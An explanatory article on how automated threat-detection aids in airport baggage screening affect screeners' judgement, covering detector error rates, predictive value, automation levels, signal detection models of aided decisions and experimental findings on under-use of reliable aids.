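# How automated decision aids affect human judgement in threat detection

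## What is a decision aid in threat detection, and how does it differ from full automation?

A decision aid in threat detection is software that flags, grades or ranks items that may conceal a threat, while a person keeps the decision about each item. The most familiar example is at airport checkpoints, where software draws a coloured frame around part of the X-ray image of a cabin bag, and a trained employee, the screener, judges whether the frame marks an explosive or something harmless. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Switzerland, describes related aids that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts, help soldiers detect enemies on a battlefield and support medical diagnosis.

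Full automation would remove that judgement, because a machine would both examine the item and decide what happens to it. Several arrangements lie between a screener with no help and a checkpoint with no screener, and airports already use more than one of them, sometimes with the same software. The differences matter because people and machines make different mistakes. The procedure determines what a person can see and overrule, and therefore whether they can correct a machine's mistake or wrongly dismiss a correct alarm.

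### One bag at the checkpoint

When a passenger puts a bag on the belt, a scanner takes one or more X-ray images of it, and a screener inspects them on a monitor. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) describe this inspection as a visual search followed by a decision, both completed within seconds. The screener either judges the bag harmless, and the passenger collects it, or sends it to secondary search, where staff typically test it for traces of explosive and go through it by hand. A "threat" answer therefore means that somebody should look inside the bag, not that the screener claims to have found a bomb.

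A screener's decision about a bag has one of four outcomes. If the bag contains a prohibited item, sending it to secondary search is a hit and letting it go is a miss. If the bag is harmless, sending it to secondary search is a false alarm and letting it go is a correct rejection. The same terms apply to a machine that either alarms on a bag or stays silent. Secondary search corrects a false alarm after a few minutes and some annoyance, but a missed item continues towards the aircraft, and no later step at the checkpoint will find it.

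The hit rate is the share of bags with a prohibited item that the screener (or machine) reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener reports. Judging performance requires both rates because, as Sterchi and colleagues point out, somebody who answered "threat" to every bag would have a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%. So a higher hit rate can come from better sensitivity, which is the ability to tell threats from harmless items, or from a looser criterion, which means the person needs less evidence before answering "threat".

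The remaining quantity is prevalence, the share of all bags that contain a target. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and a screener who never sees a target is hard to test. Airports therefore raise prevalence artificially with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored pictures of guns, knives, explosives and other threats into the images of real passengers' bags. This brings prohibited items up to about 2–4% of images. Airports and authorities also run covert tests in which people carry dummy threats through the checkpoint. Counting both, CASRA puts simulated explosives at 1–2% of the images a screener inspects.

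### Detection by material and detection by shape

Screeners can learn to find most bombs. Computer-based training teaches them to recognise the parts of an improvised explosive device (IED), which are a power source, a triggering device, a detonator and an explosive charge, connected by wires. The charge alone, which researchers call a bare explosive, is much harder to recognise because it often looks like any other lump of organic matter. A passenger who got it past the checkpoint could connect it to the other components afterwards.

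Explosives detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB) exist largely for this problem. The scanner measures how the contents of the bag absorb X-rays, and the software puts a red frame around any area whose material resembles an explosive. A bare explosive has no characteristic outline, so a detector that works by material has an advantage over the eye. However, these systems also raise many false alarms. Machines that meet the European standard C2 find 80–90% of explosives and alarm on about 20% of harmless bags, according to the CASRA newsletter. By 2021, some scanners that take images of the bag from several angles had a false alarm rate below 10% and a hit rate above 80%. Airports and manufacturers expected scanners based on computed tomography (CT), which build a three-dimensional image, to bring the false alarm rate below 5%.

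An EDSCB does not detect knives. In 2024, David Pekoske, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), said the scanners boxed explosives on the screen but left officers to spot firearms and knives, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). Software that detects such items is called an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS). It uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers that learn from example images) to recognise objects by their shape.

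The best overview of these products is CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of ten vendors. Nearly all the systems detected guns, knives and other sharp objects. Most vendors also mentioned gun parts, ammunition or tools, and some systems covered power banks, e-cigarettes, hand grenades or large electronic devices. Detection usually took from under a second to a few seconds. The software may run in the scanner, on a server, or on a separate computer between the scanner and the monitor. The screener normally sees a coloured frame around the item. Most systems can also name the threat category, although few do so by default, and finer categories lead to more classification errors.

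The vendors who answered CASRA's question about performance reported detection rates above 80% for almost every category, and often above 90%. Rates were slightly higher for guns than for knives. False alarm rates ranged from almost zero to 10% and averaged below 5%. These figures may be unreliable because each vendor used its own collection of prohibited items and several vendors gave no figures. CASRA itself treats the results as a rough estimate.

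Shape detectors are also less able to recognise an item that lies beneath other dense objects or points straight at the camera. A second viewing angle helps, and a CT image helps more, though at lower spatial resolution. Detectors can also mistake a long metal support in a bag's frame for a knife. Vendors say they need hundreds or thousands of images to train a system on one type of item. Pictures of real weapons in real bags are expensive to collect, so some vendors merge images of threats into images of harmless luggage. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released synthetic images to developers for training, with fewer false alarms as a stated goal. The set contains 250 images, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*, which is small compared with what vendors say they need.

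### What an alarm is worth

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe how a detector handles bags whose contents the tester already knows. A screener at work has the opposite problem. The detector has alarmed, the contents are unknown, and the screener needs the probability that this particular alarm is true. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence as much as on the detector. Write p for the prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate. True alarms then make up a share p × H of all bags, false alarms make up a share (1 − p) × F, and

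PPV = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F).

If 20 of 1,000 bags contain a simulated explosive, the prevalence is 2%, the upper end of what CASRA gives for a working checkpoint. A detector with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, about the standard of multi-view EDSCB in 2021, would alarm on 17 of the 20 explosives and on 196 of the 980 other bags. Only 17 of about 213 alarms would be true, a PPV of 8%, so most of the red frames a screener sees would be false alarms even though the detector finds most of the explosives.

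Manufacturers can set a detector to require more evidence before it alarms. CASRA considered such a version, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that is just as good at telling explosives from harmless material. It produces 12 true alarms and 49 false ones, which raises the PPV to 20%, but it misses eight explosives instead of three. Another option is to keep the sensitive detector but switch it on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk. Measured over all bags, its hit rate then drops to 21% and its false alarm rate to 5%.

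| Detector, applied to 1,000 bags with 20 explosives | True alarms | Explosives without an alarm | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% hit rate, 20% false alarm rate | 17 | 3 | 196 | 8% |
| 60% hit rate, 5% false alarm rate | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 86%/20% detector, active for a quarter of bags | 4 | 16 | 49 | 8% |

The bottom two rows have the same number of false alarms but a threefold difference in explosives found. Random or risk-based switching saves work, but an alarm is exactly as likely to be true as before, because the switch removes true and false alarms in equal proportion. A stricter threshold removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones.

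Even with a better scanner, most alarms would still be false at 2% prevalence. With a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the level that manufacturers hoped for from CT, the PPV is only 26%. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. These figures count test items as targets. If one bag in a million held a real bomb, a detector with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate would produce roughly 230,000 false alarms for each true one.

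Targets are more common in experiments than at real checkpoints. In CASRA's simulation, the 86%/20% detector had a PPV of 30% and the 60%/5% detector a PPV of 50%. These values imply that roughly 8–9% of the images contained explosives. Researchers need that many to collect enough decisions about targets in a reasonable time, but it means that screeners in such a study can trust an alarm much more than screeners at a checkpoint can.

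### Types and levels of automation

Different parts of a checkpoint's work can be automated to different degrees, so no single level of automation describes the whole checkpoint. The standard way to describe this comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four functions that roughly follow human information processing: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each function a little, a lot or not at all.

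They used a ten-level scale to describe how far a computer automates the choice of what to do. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it does everything without involving the person.

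At a checkpoint, gathering information means taking the X-ray image, which a machine has always done. Analysing it means finding the areas that might hide a threat, and EDSCB and APIDS are used at this stage. The decision is whether to return the bag or send it to secondary search. Carrying out the decision means diverting the bag and, where necessary, opening it, and staff everywhere still open bags by hand. Airports' arrangements differ mainly at the decision stage.

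The scale gives each function one level, but a checkpoint can treat a detector's two possible outputs differently. The machine may decide what happens to every bag with an alarm while a person decides what happens to every bag without one, or the other way round. The choice of what to do with a bag therefore needs two entries on the scale, one for each output.

### Four ways to divide the decision

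| Arrangement | What the screener sees | What the screener can overrule | Machine errors the screener can still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Every image, unmarked | Nothing, since there is no machine verdict | None arise |
| On-screen alarm resolution | Every image, with frames where the machine has alarmed | Alarms and silences | False alarms and misses |
| Automated decision | Every image | Silences only | Misses only |
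| Alarm-only viewing | Only images with an alarm | Alarms only | False alarms only |

**With no aid**, the screener searches all 1,000 images and decides about each one, which is level 1 of the scale. The machine gives no advice that could mislead the screener, but it also can't point out a threat the screener misses, such as the bare explosive that looks like a block of marzipan. US checkpoints still normally worked this way for guns and knives when Pekoske spoke in 2024, although the same scanners already drew boxes around explosives.

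In **on-screen alarm resolution**, the screener again sees all 1,000 images, and with the 86%/20% detector about 213 of them carry a red frame. The frame is a suggestion, roughly level 4. The screener can dismiss it and return the bag, or accept it and send the bag to secondary search, and can also send a bag that has no frame. This arrangement leaves the most room for human judgement. A good screener could dismiss all 196 false alarms, accept the 17 true ones and find the three explosives the detector missed, but a bad or tired screener could dismiss the true alarms too. CASRA counts this as low-level automation, and it is the clearest example of a decision aid.

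The idea is also old. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored tests of the CTX 5000, a CT scanner that automatically detected explosives in checked baggage. Maguire and Dunn, who evaluated threat image projection on that machine, noted that its operators had to learn to tell innocent bags that set off the alarm from genuine threats. American officials use "alarm resolution" more broadly. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2023), it covers everything officers do to find out whether an alarm on a person or a bag reflects an actual prohibited item, which would include opening the bag.

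Under **automated decision**, every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of it. This is about level 7 automation for those bags, since the machine diverts them and informs staff. The screener still decides on bags without an alarm. The great attraction is that screeners cannot dismiss a true alarm, but false alarms must also be searched, so all 213 bags in the example go to secondary search. CASRA considers an alarm rate of 20% impractical because trace detection and manual search slow the whole checkpoint. Computer simulations suggest that airports could resolve alarms on 5% of bags this way without extra staff.

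The EDSCB does not detect guns and knives, and it misses some IEDs that a person can recognise from their wires and detonators, so CASRA wants screeners to keep inspecting images for all of these under either procedure. With automated decision, people still resolve alarms, but they do it at the search table instead of the monitor and have much better evidence because they can examine the bag itself.

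**Alarm-only viewing.** The screener sees an image only when the machine has alarmed on it. Vendors and the TSA usually call this "image on alarm only". The screener judges the images of the 213 alarmed bags much as in on-screen alarm resolution. The other 787 bags go straight back to their owners without anyone viewing their images, and three of them contain an explosive. With the 60%/5% detector, the screener would view only 61 images, and eight explosives would pass among the other 939 bags. The decision to clear a bag is now close to the top of the scale, though a person still decides about every alarm.

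The effect of the alarm threshold therefore depends on the procedure. With automated decision, a detector that alarms too readily sends too many bags to be searched, while a strict one leaves more threats for the screener to find. With alarm-only viewing, no one looks at the images the detector clears, so any threats a strict detector misses go unnoticed. A loose threshold would be better there, though it would give screeners more images to review.

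Alarm-only viewing also cannot work with an EDSCB alone, since a bag with a pistol and no explosive would raise no alarm and would never appear on the screen. Alarm-only viewing requires detectors for every kind of item the airport wants to stop. If a material detector and a shape detector each alarm independently on 5% of harmless bags, about 10% of harmless bags will trigger at least one of them, so the screener sees roughly one image in ten. Items that neither detector covers go through.

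Automated decision lets the machine decide about images that trigger an alarm, while alarm-only viewing lets it decide about those that don't. Combining the two leaves the screener at the monitor with nothing to decide, which is full automation of the image judgement. Airports already use something similar to screen passengers' bodies. For privacy reasons, the TSA introduced automatic target recognition on its body scanners. The software marked the location of a possible threat on a generic outline of a person, so the agency no longer needed an officer in a separate room to look at passengers' images.

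The same detector can therefore aid the decision at one airport and make it at another. The 86%/20% EDSCB raises the same 213 alarms whether or not a screener may dismiss them. According to CASRA, in 2021 most countries used such machines with an automated decision and some used on-screen alarm resolution. The two groups are not separated by any change in the software. A procedure can also shift the decision without changing the equipment. CASRA recommends that managers instruct screeners to send every alarmed bag to secondary search where the PPV is below 50%. The screener then still presses the button, but has no more say over the alarm than under an automated decision. Experiments are needed to determine which arrangement finds more threats, because a machine's specifications don't show this.

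### Where airports stand in 2026

Automatic detection of explosives in cabin baggage is established, but shape detection is only now moving from trials into routine use, with European regulators ahead of American ones. The European Commission (2023) amended the EU's detailed aviation security measures to cover software that automatically detects prohibited items, and also changed the measures for EDSCB and other equipment. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, tests products against a common performance standard. On 7 January 2026, ECAC (2026) listed only one APIDS product at Standard 1, software from the Israeli company SeeTrue for two related CT scanners. In April it added software from Smiths Detection, a British manufacturer, for the company's own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner. That software is also on the July list (ECAC, 2026).

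ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that ECAC's evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that this responsibility stays with the authority in each member state. The term "ECAC certification", which both companies use, is therefore not quite accurate. SeeTrue had national approval from the Netherlands in April 2025, and Airport Industry-News mentions Dutch and German approvals for Smiths. In July 2026 the Italian authority certified the Smiths software with two further types of tray for all Italian airports, as Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* reported.

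The largest known installation is at Frankfurt. Fraport, the airport's operator, announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* the regular use of APIDS in all terminals, on more than 50 Smiths Detection CT scanners, after several months of testing with the German Federal Police. Passenger Terminal Today dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. Fraport calls the deployment a first in Europe, which seems to conflict with SeeTrue's claim two weeks earlier that airports were already using its approved software, though Fraport may have meant the scale. In April, Smiths Detection installed another 21 scanners in Frankfurt's new Terminal 3, which it also advertises as having automatic detection (Smiths Detection, 2026).

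Fraport stresses that security staff make the final decisions about the items that the software detects, which makes APIDS at Frankfurt a decision aid for handling alarms. Fraport's statement does not show whether the airport uses on-screen alarm resolution or alarm-only viewing, because staff decide about alarms in both. To tell which it uses, we would need to know whether anyone looks at the images without an alarm.

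Manufacturers openly aim for alarm-only viewing. SeeTrue (2026) says that APIDS at Standard 1 makes this possible when combined with an EDSCB at standard C3, the European class for scanners that can examine bags with liquids and electronics left inside. Together they provide the shape and material detection that alarm-only viewing needs. The company also reports "immediate gains in throughput" at airports that have adopted it, without giving a figure. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, describes the Smiths system as approved for alarm-only workflows too.

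In the United States, the motive is partly the number of images. Pekoske told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that a summer day with 3.1 million passengers meant well over six million images, and that constant review was very tiring for officers, according to CDO Magazine's *TSA to use AI to detect prohibited items at US airports*. If officers reviewed only one image in ten, they would look at about 600,000. He expected them to concentrate harder on an image when they knew the technology had flagged it, though this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

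The TSA has since tried alarm-only viewing on real passengers' belongings. On 16 June 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that the agency and a DHS laboratory had used its software at Nashville International Airport in what the company calls a field operational assessment. This followed laboratory tests under a May 2023 agreement and a demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas. The announcement comes from the vendor and gives no hit rate, false alarm rate or measurement of speed, so the Nashville trial is evidence that the TSA is seriously considering alarm-only viewing, but not yet of how well it works.

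On 28 August, Passenger Terminal Today reported that prohibited item software from Smiths Detection had received the TSA's Level 2AB certification. The software flags bags that need an operator's attention. Level 2AB is a standard for detecting explosives, so an airport can learn little from the certification about how well the software detects guns and knives. A lack of money may also limit the use of new screening technology. Officials told CBS News in September 2026 that scanners can already tell water from other liquids, but that the TSA has not bought enough of them for nationwide use and cannot afford to (*Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*).

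## How should an operator combine the aid's signal with what they see?

When a red frame appears on the image of a bag, the screener has two pieces of evidence, the frame and the image, and neither is conclusive. We can calculate how much weight to give the frame if we know how well the detector and the screener each perform alone.

### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

The calculation uses signal detection theory, which treats the evidence an observer gets from an image as a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that a target is present. Harmless bags vary, so a tangle of chargers may look more suspicious than a folded jumper. Bags with a target look more suspicious on average, but a target under a laptop may be barely visible. Plotting how often each strength of evidence occurs therefore gives two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for bags with a target.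 The observer chooses a point on the scale, called the criterion, and reports a threat whenever the evidence exceeds it.

Because the curves overlap, no criterion avoids every error. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the 86%/20% detector, d' is 1.08 − (−0.84), or 1.92. A d' of 0 is guessing, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a d' of 5 as nearly perfect. The usual measure of the criterion is

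c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

which is positive for a strict observer and negative for a lenient one. It comes to −0.12 for the 86%/20% detector and +0.70 for the version with a 60% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The stricter version has a d' of 1.90, so the two differ almost entirely in criterion.

The formula for d' assumes that both curves are equally wide, and for baggage they probably aren't. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 airport screeners judge some images as they normally would and others with a greater readiness to report threats. The screeners' d' fell when they became more lenient, although a valid measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others, which widens the curve for bags with a target. The researchers recommend calculating a second measure as well,

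d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)],

where s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the target curve. A value of 0.6 kept the measure constant in the first experiment, and confidence ratings from 124 screeners in a second one gave an estimate of 0.5. Suppose a screener goes from an 80% hit rate and 5% false alarms to 91% and 20%. Her d' falls from 2.5 to 2.2, while d_a, with s at 0.6, stays at 2.2. An aid that merely makes screeners readier to report threats could therefore appear to have damaged their sensitivity. The studies of aided decisions below still use d' with equal widths, and so do the calculations.

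### One criterion after an alarm, another after silence

In 1985 Sorkin and Woods analysed an alarm and the person monitoring it as a single detection system, and in the same year Robinson and Sorkin proposed what is now called the contingent criterion model. In this model, the operator judges the image after the aid has responded, using a lenient criterion if it raised an alarm and a strict one if it didn't. The aid's response changes how much evidence the operator needs to report a threat, but not how well they can tell threats from harmless items.

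Bayes' rule determines how far apart the two criteria should be. It is easiest to work with odds, meaning the probability that a bag contains a target divided by the probability that it doesn't. An alarm multiplies the odds by the detector's hit rate over its false alarm rate. Silence multiplies them by the share of targets the detector misses over the share of harmless bags it clears. For the 86%/20% detector these two likelihood ratios are

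alarm: 0.86 / 0.20 = 4.3
silence: 0.14 / 0.80 = 0.175

At 2% prevalence, the odds that a bag contains a target start at 1 to 49. An alarm raises them to 4.3 to 49, which is the PPV of 8% again. If there is no alarm, they fall to 0.175 to 49, or about one target in 280 bags.

The image then multiplies the odds a second time. If x is the strength of the evidence, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves, the likelihood ratio of the image is e to the power d' × x. The operator should report a threat once the combined odds exceed some level k, which is low if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Taking logarithms, and writing L for the aid's likelihood ratio, the criterion belongs at

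x = (ln k − ln(odds beforehand) − ln L) / d'

Costs and prevalence enter both criteria in the same way, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. For an operator with a d' of 1.5,

gap = (ln 4.3 − ln 0.175) / 1.5 = ln(4.3 / 0.175) / 1.5 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations.

This gap is wider than the distance between the two curves. When targets are rarer, the operator should be stricter after both alarms and silences, but the gap should stay the same. A more sensitive operator, with a d' of 3, would need a gap of only 1.1, because their own observations deserve more weight.

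To calculate hit and false-alarm rates, suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad and that half the bags contain a target. An operator working alone should then set the criterion at 0. With the aid, the operator should move it to −0.97 after an alarm and to +1.16 if there is no alarm. The same criteria are right at 2% prevalence if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Who decides | Targets reported | Harmless bags reported |
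|---|---|---|
| Operator alone (d' = 1.5) | 77% | 23% |
| Detector alone (d' = 1.92) | 86% | 20% |
| Ideal operator, bags with an alarm | 96% | 59% |
| Ideal operator, bags without an alarm | 34% | 3% |
| Ideal operator with the detector, all bags | 87% | 14% |

Even the ideal operator accepts more than half of the detector's false alarms and finds only a third of the targets it missed. The operator and detector together do better than either alone, but most of the gain over the detector alone is in the false alarm rate, which falls from 20% to 14%. The hit rate rises by only one percentage point.

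The model makes the simplifying assumption that an alarm changes only the operator's criterion. A frame also directs the eye to part of the image, and an operator may search more carefully after an alarm. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, mention experimental data suggesting that people's sensitivity differs depending on whether an alert is present. In a search experiment they describe, people looking for a longer line among 16 benefited from a cue only when it indicated where to look. The model may therefore understate what a good operator could gain from a real red frame.

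### The best that two detectors can do together

If the aid passed on its full evidence and the operator weighted both sources correctly, their joint sensitivity would be

d' (joint) = √(d' (operator)² + d' (aid)²),

or √(1.5² + 1.92²) = 2.44 in the example. No way of combining the two can exceed this as long as their errors are independent. The correct weights are proportional to each detector's d', but they hardly matter here. An operator who gave the two sources equal weight would still reach 2.42.

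The ideal operator in the table has a joint d' of only 2.21. The difference arises because the detector answers only yes or no. A bag that barely exceeds the alarm threshold gets the same red frame as one that exceeds it by far, so the operator can't treat the first alarm as weak and the second as strong. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible result with a binary aid for many pairs of sensitivities, and found that a simple formula approximates it well:

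d' (joint, binary aid) ≈ √(d' (operator)² + d' (aid)² − 0.3 × d' (operator) × d' (aid))

This gives 2.25 for the example, slightly above 2.21 because it also assumes that the aid's threshold is set to suit the operator. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment, uses the same approximation alongside the exact method.

According to Meyer and Kuchar, a binary aid helps most when person and aid are about equally good. An operator with a d' of 1 can reach a joint d' of at best 1.3 with an equally good aid, 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid whose d' is 2. In the last case, the operator adds almost nothing. A person in that position may formally make every decision yet have little effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure this effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

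All these figures assume that the person and the aid err independently. Among bags with a target, the operator must be no more likely to miss the ones the aid missed than the ones it caught, and the same must hold for false alarms on harmless bags. This assumption is optimistic when both use the same X-ray image. For example, a knife that points straight at the camera is hard for both a shape detector and a screener to recognise. An explosives detector relies on material and a screener largely on shape, so their errors may overlap less, but a dense object on top of the explosive could still hide it from both.

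Overlap reduces what the pair can achieve. If the evidence of the two detectors has a correlation of r among bags of the same kind, the upper bound becomes

d' (joint) = √((d' (operator)² + d' (aid)² − 2r × d' (operator) × d' (aid)) / (1 − r²))

With r = 0.5, the bound in the example drops from 2.44 to 2.02, barely above the detector's 1.92 on its own. The operator's correct criteria change too, and an operator who kept them 2.1 standard deviations apart would be counting some of the same evidence twice. To estimate r, airports would need to know which targets their screeners and detectors both miss, and separate hit rates don't show this.

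### When an aid does harm

An operator who weights a binary aid correctly never does worse for having it, since the correct weight for a useless aid is zero. An operator who weights it wrongly can do worse. For example, if the operator's sensitivity (d') is 1.5 and the aid's is 0.5, the best joint sensitivity by Meyer and Kuchar's formula is 1.51, a gain of 0.01. If the operator just obeys the aid, sensitivity falls to 0.5.

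The same problem also arises when the aid is much better than the person. If the aid's d' is 3, the pair could reach about 3.15, but an operator who ignores the aid stays at 1.5, and one who overrules it too often ends up between 1.5 and 3. In both cases, always following the aid would have been better. When the two are about equally good, mistakes in weighting reduce performance much less, because obeying the aid and ignoring it give similar results.

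People give useful aids too little weight and uninformative aids too much. In experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave useful aids less weight than they deserved. In a simulated production task, participants also kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the machine's state. They relied more on better aids, but did not adjust enough for the difference in quality. Similarly, CASRA refers to several studies in which operators complied more with alarms that had a higher positive predictive value (PPV).

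### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley measured the size of this failure with a task unrelated to baggage. Their 113 participants, recruited at an Australian university, looked at squares of random blue and orange dots, split 52% to 48%, and decided which colour was more common. A cover story described the squares as mineral samples to be sorted. After practising both with and without an aid, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether the answer was correct.

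The aid had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the participants knew this percentage. Its judgement appeared for one second before each image. In the first and third experiments, the judgement included a number showing the strength of the evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and in the second it was only a colour. In the third experiment, participants also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

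The aid raised participants' sensitivity (d') by an average of 0.54 across the three experiments. But participants still gave the wrong answer on about 10% of aided trials, while the aid was wrong on only 7%. They would have made fewer errors by always following the aid's suggestion.

To describe the shortfall more precisely, Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven rules for combining two judgements. The third column shows the result of applying each rule to the operator and detector from the example above.

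| Rule | How the pair decides | d' in the baggage example | Participants' d' compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sources of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 2.44 | 1.00 lower |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both with equal weights | 2.42 | 0.92 lower |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Operator uses the two ideal criteria | 2.21 | 0.69 lower |
| Either one | Reports a target if person or aid does | 2.16 | 0.46 lower |
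| Best decides | Follows whichever is more sensitive | 1.92 | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | Operator defers to the aid as often as it is right | 1.84 | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | 1.70 | 0.27 higher |

Participants came closest to probability matching, the second-worst rule, but they weren't following it, because somebody who defers to the aid 93% of the time would agree with it far more often than they did. Their criteria moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, to −0.54 after one answer from the aid and +0.60 after the other, when the ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19. Bartlett and McCarley think that people use two criteria and keep them too close together. A rival account, in which people defer on a random share of trials, fitted the data equally well, but only by assuming that this share varied evenly from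 none to all, which the researchers considered implausible. If people use two criteria, they are more likely to overrule the aid when they are very sure of what they see, whereas if they defer at random, their certainty doesn't affect whether they defer.

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, repeated the comparison with a task closer to checkpoint screening. Participants searched coloured X-ray images of bags for a knife, with and without a 93%-reliable aid whose verdict appeared as text. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common targets were. This time performance was closest to the coin flip, and similar in all three experiments. In the example above, a coin flip gives the pair 1.70, well below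 the detector's own 1.92.

This result doesn't measure how working screeners use an aid, because a text verdict doesn't point to a place in the image as a frame does, and a simulated task carries none of the consequences of a missed bomb. Still, people used the aid less efficiently when the task changed from dots to bags, which suggests that the laboratory result wasn't due to an artificial task.

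Later experiments varied the aid's accuracy and the format of its judgement. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved performance. Yet participants came closest to their best possible performance with the 60% aid, because an aid that inaccurate should mostly be ignored. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley found that changing the format did not make participants use the aid more efficiently.

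*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a larger test of the same pattern, in which 127 participants used aids of varying reliability on tasks of varying difficulty. They were furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had the most to gain from the aid. If screeners behave like these participants and can overrule the detector, buying a better one may improve the checkpoint by much less than its specifications suggest.

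### How reliable must an aid be?

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be comes from Wickens and Dixon, who pooled the results of earlier experiments in 2007 and estimated that aids help people if they are right more than about 70% of the time. Below that level, people did worse with the aid than without it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at about 75%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.35. They warned that people may keep depending on an aid below this threshold even when they would do better to ignore it.

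This threshold is a useful summary of past experiments but a poor general rule. In theory, an aid's value depends on how good it is compared with the operator, so there is no fixed threshold. An aid with a d' of 1.35 could help a novice and be nearly worthless to an expert. The harm below the threshold also depends on people giving a bad aid too much weight, which they don't always do. Bartlett's participants got no benefit from the 60% aid, but they largely avoided being misled by it.

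An aid's "reliability" is also hard to interpret in baggage screening, because the share of correct answers depends on prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the detector with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate is right about 80% of the time. The version with rates of 60% and 5% is right about 94% of the time, although its d' is nearly identical. An aid that never alarmed would be right 98% of the time. The conversion from 75% to a d' of 1.35 holds only if an aid is equally accurate with targets and with harmless items. A purchaser should therefore ask for the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and compare the resulting d' with that of the screeners.

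### Is the shortfall irrational?

Bartlett and McCarley point out that to combine the two sources ideally, their participants would have had to know how the evidence was distributed for themselves and for the aid, know how the two sensitivities compared, and calculate a weighted average on every trial. Nobody does this consciously in a few seconds. But the difficulty doesn't explain much of the shortfall, because much simpler rules would have worked better. Equal weights are almost as good as ideal ones. Participants could also have deferred to the aid when its number was high and relied on their own judgement otherwise. People can also combine judgements better than this, since McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than people paired with an aid.

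Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants were saving effort, which would explain why they made no visible use of the numbers. Saving effort is a weaker explanation for why they overruled the aid, since copying its answer would have taken the least effort and earned more points. The points made no clear difference. In another experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, researchers reduced the contrast of items to make them harder to inspect. Participants should have relied more on the cues if saving effort were their main motive, but they did not.

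Uncertainty about the aid is a more plausible explanation. By the formula for the gap, participants who moved their criteria half as far as they should have were treating a 93%-reliable aid as if it were right about 78% of the time. Believing that their own d' was twice its true value would have had the same effect. In either case, they could have combined the evidence sensibly but started from a wrong belief. Such beliefs are hard to defend in the laboratory, because participants had been told the aid's accuracy and saw the correct answer after every trial.

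A screener has a much better excuse for being cautious towards the aid. Secondary search shows which alarms were false, but nobody opens a bag that both the detector and the screener have cleared, so a threat that both miss normally goes undiscovered. Real explosives are too rare for anyone to learn the detector's hit rate from them. The screener's interests may also differ from the airport's, for instance if supervisors notice delays at the search table every day but notice misses only in a covert test. Caution can then be reasonable for the screener even when it means the checkpoint finds fewer threats.

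## Why do operators dismiss alarms that are correct?

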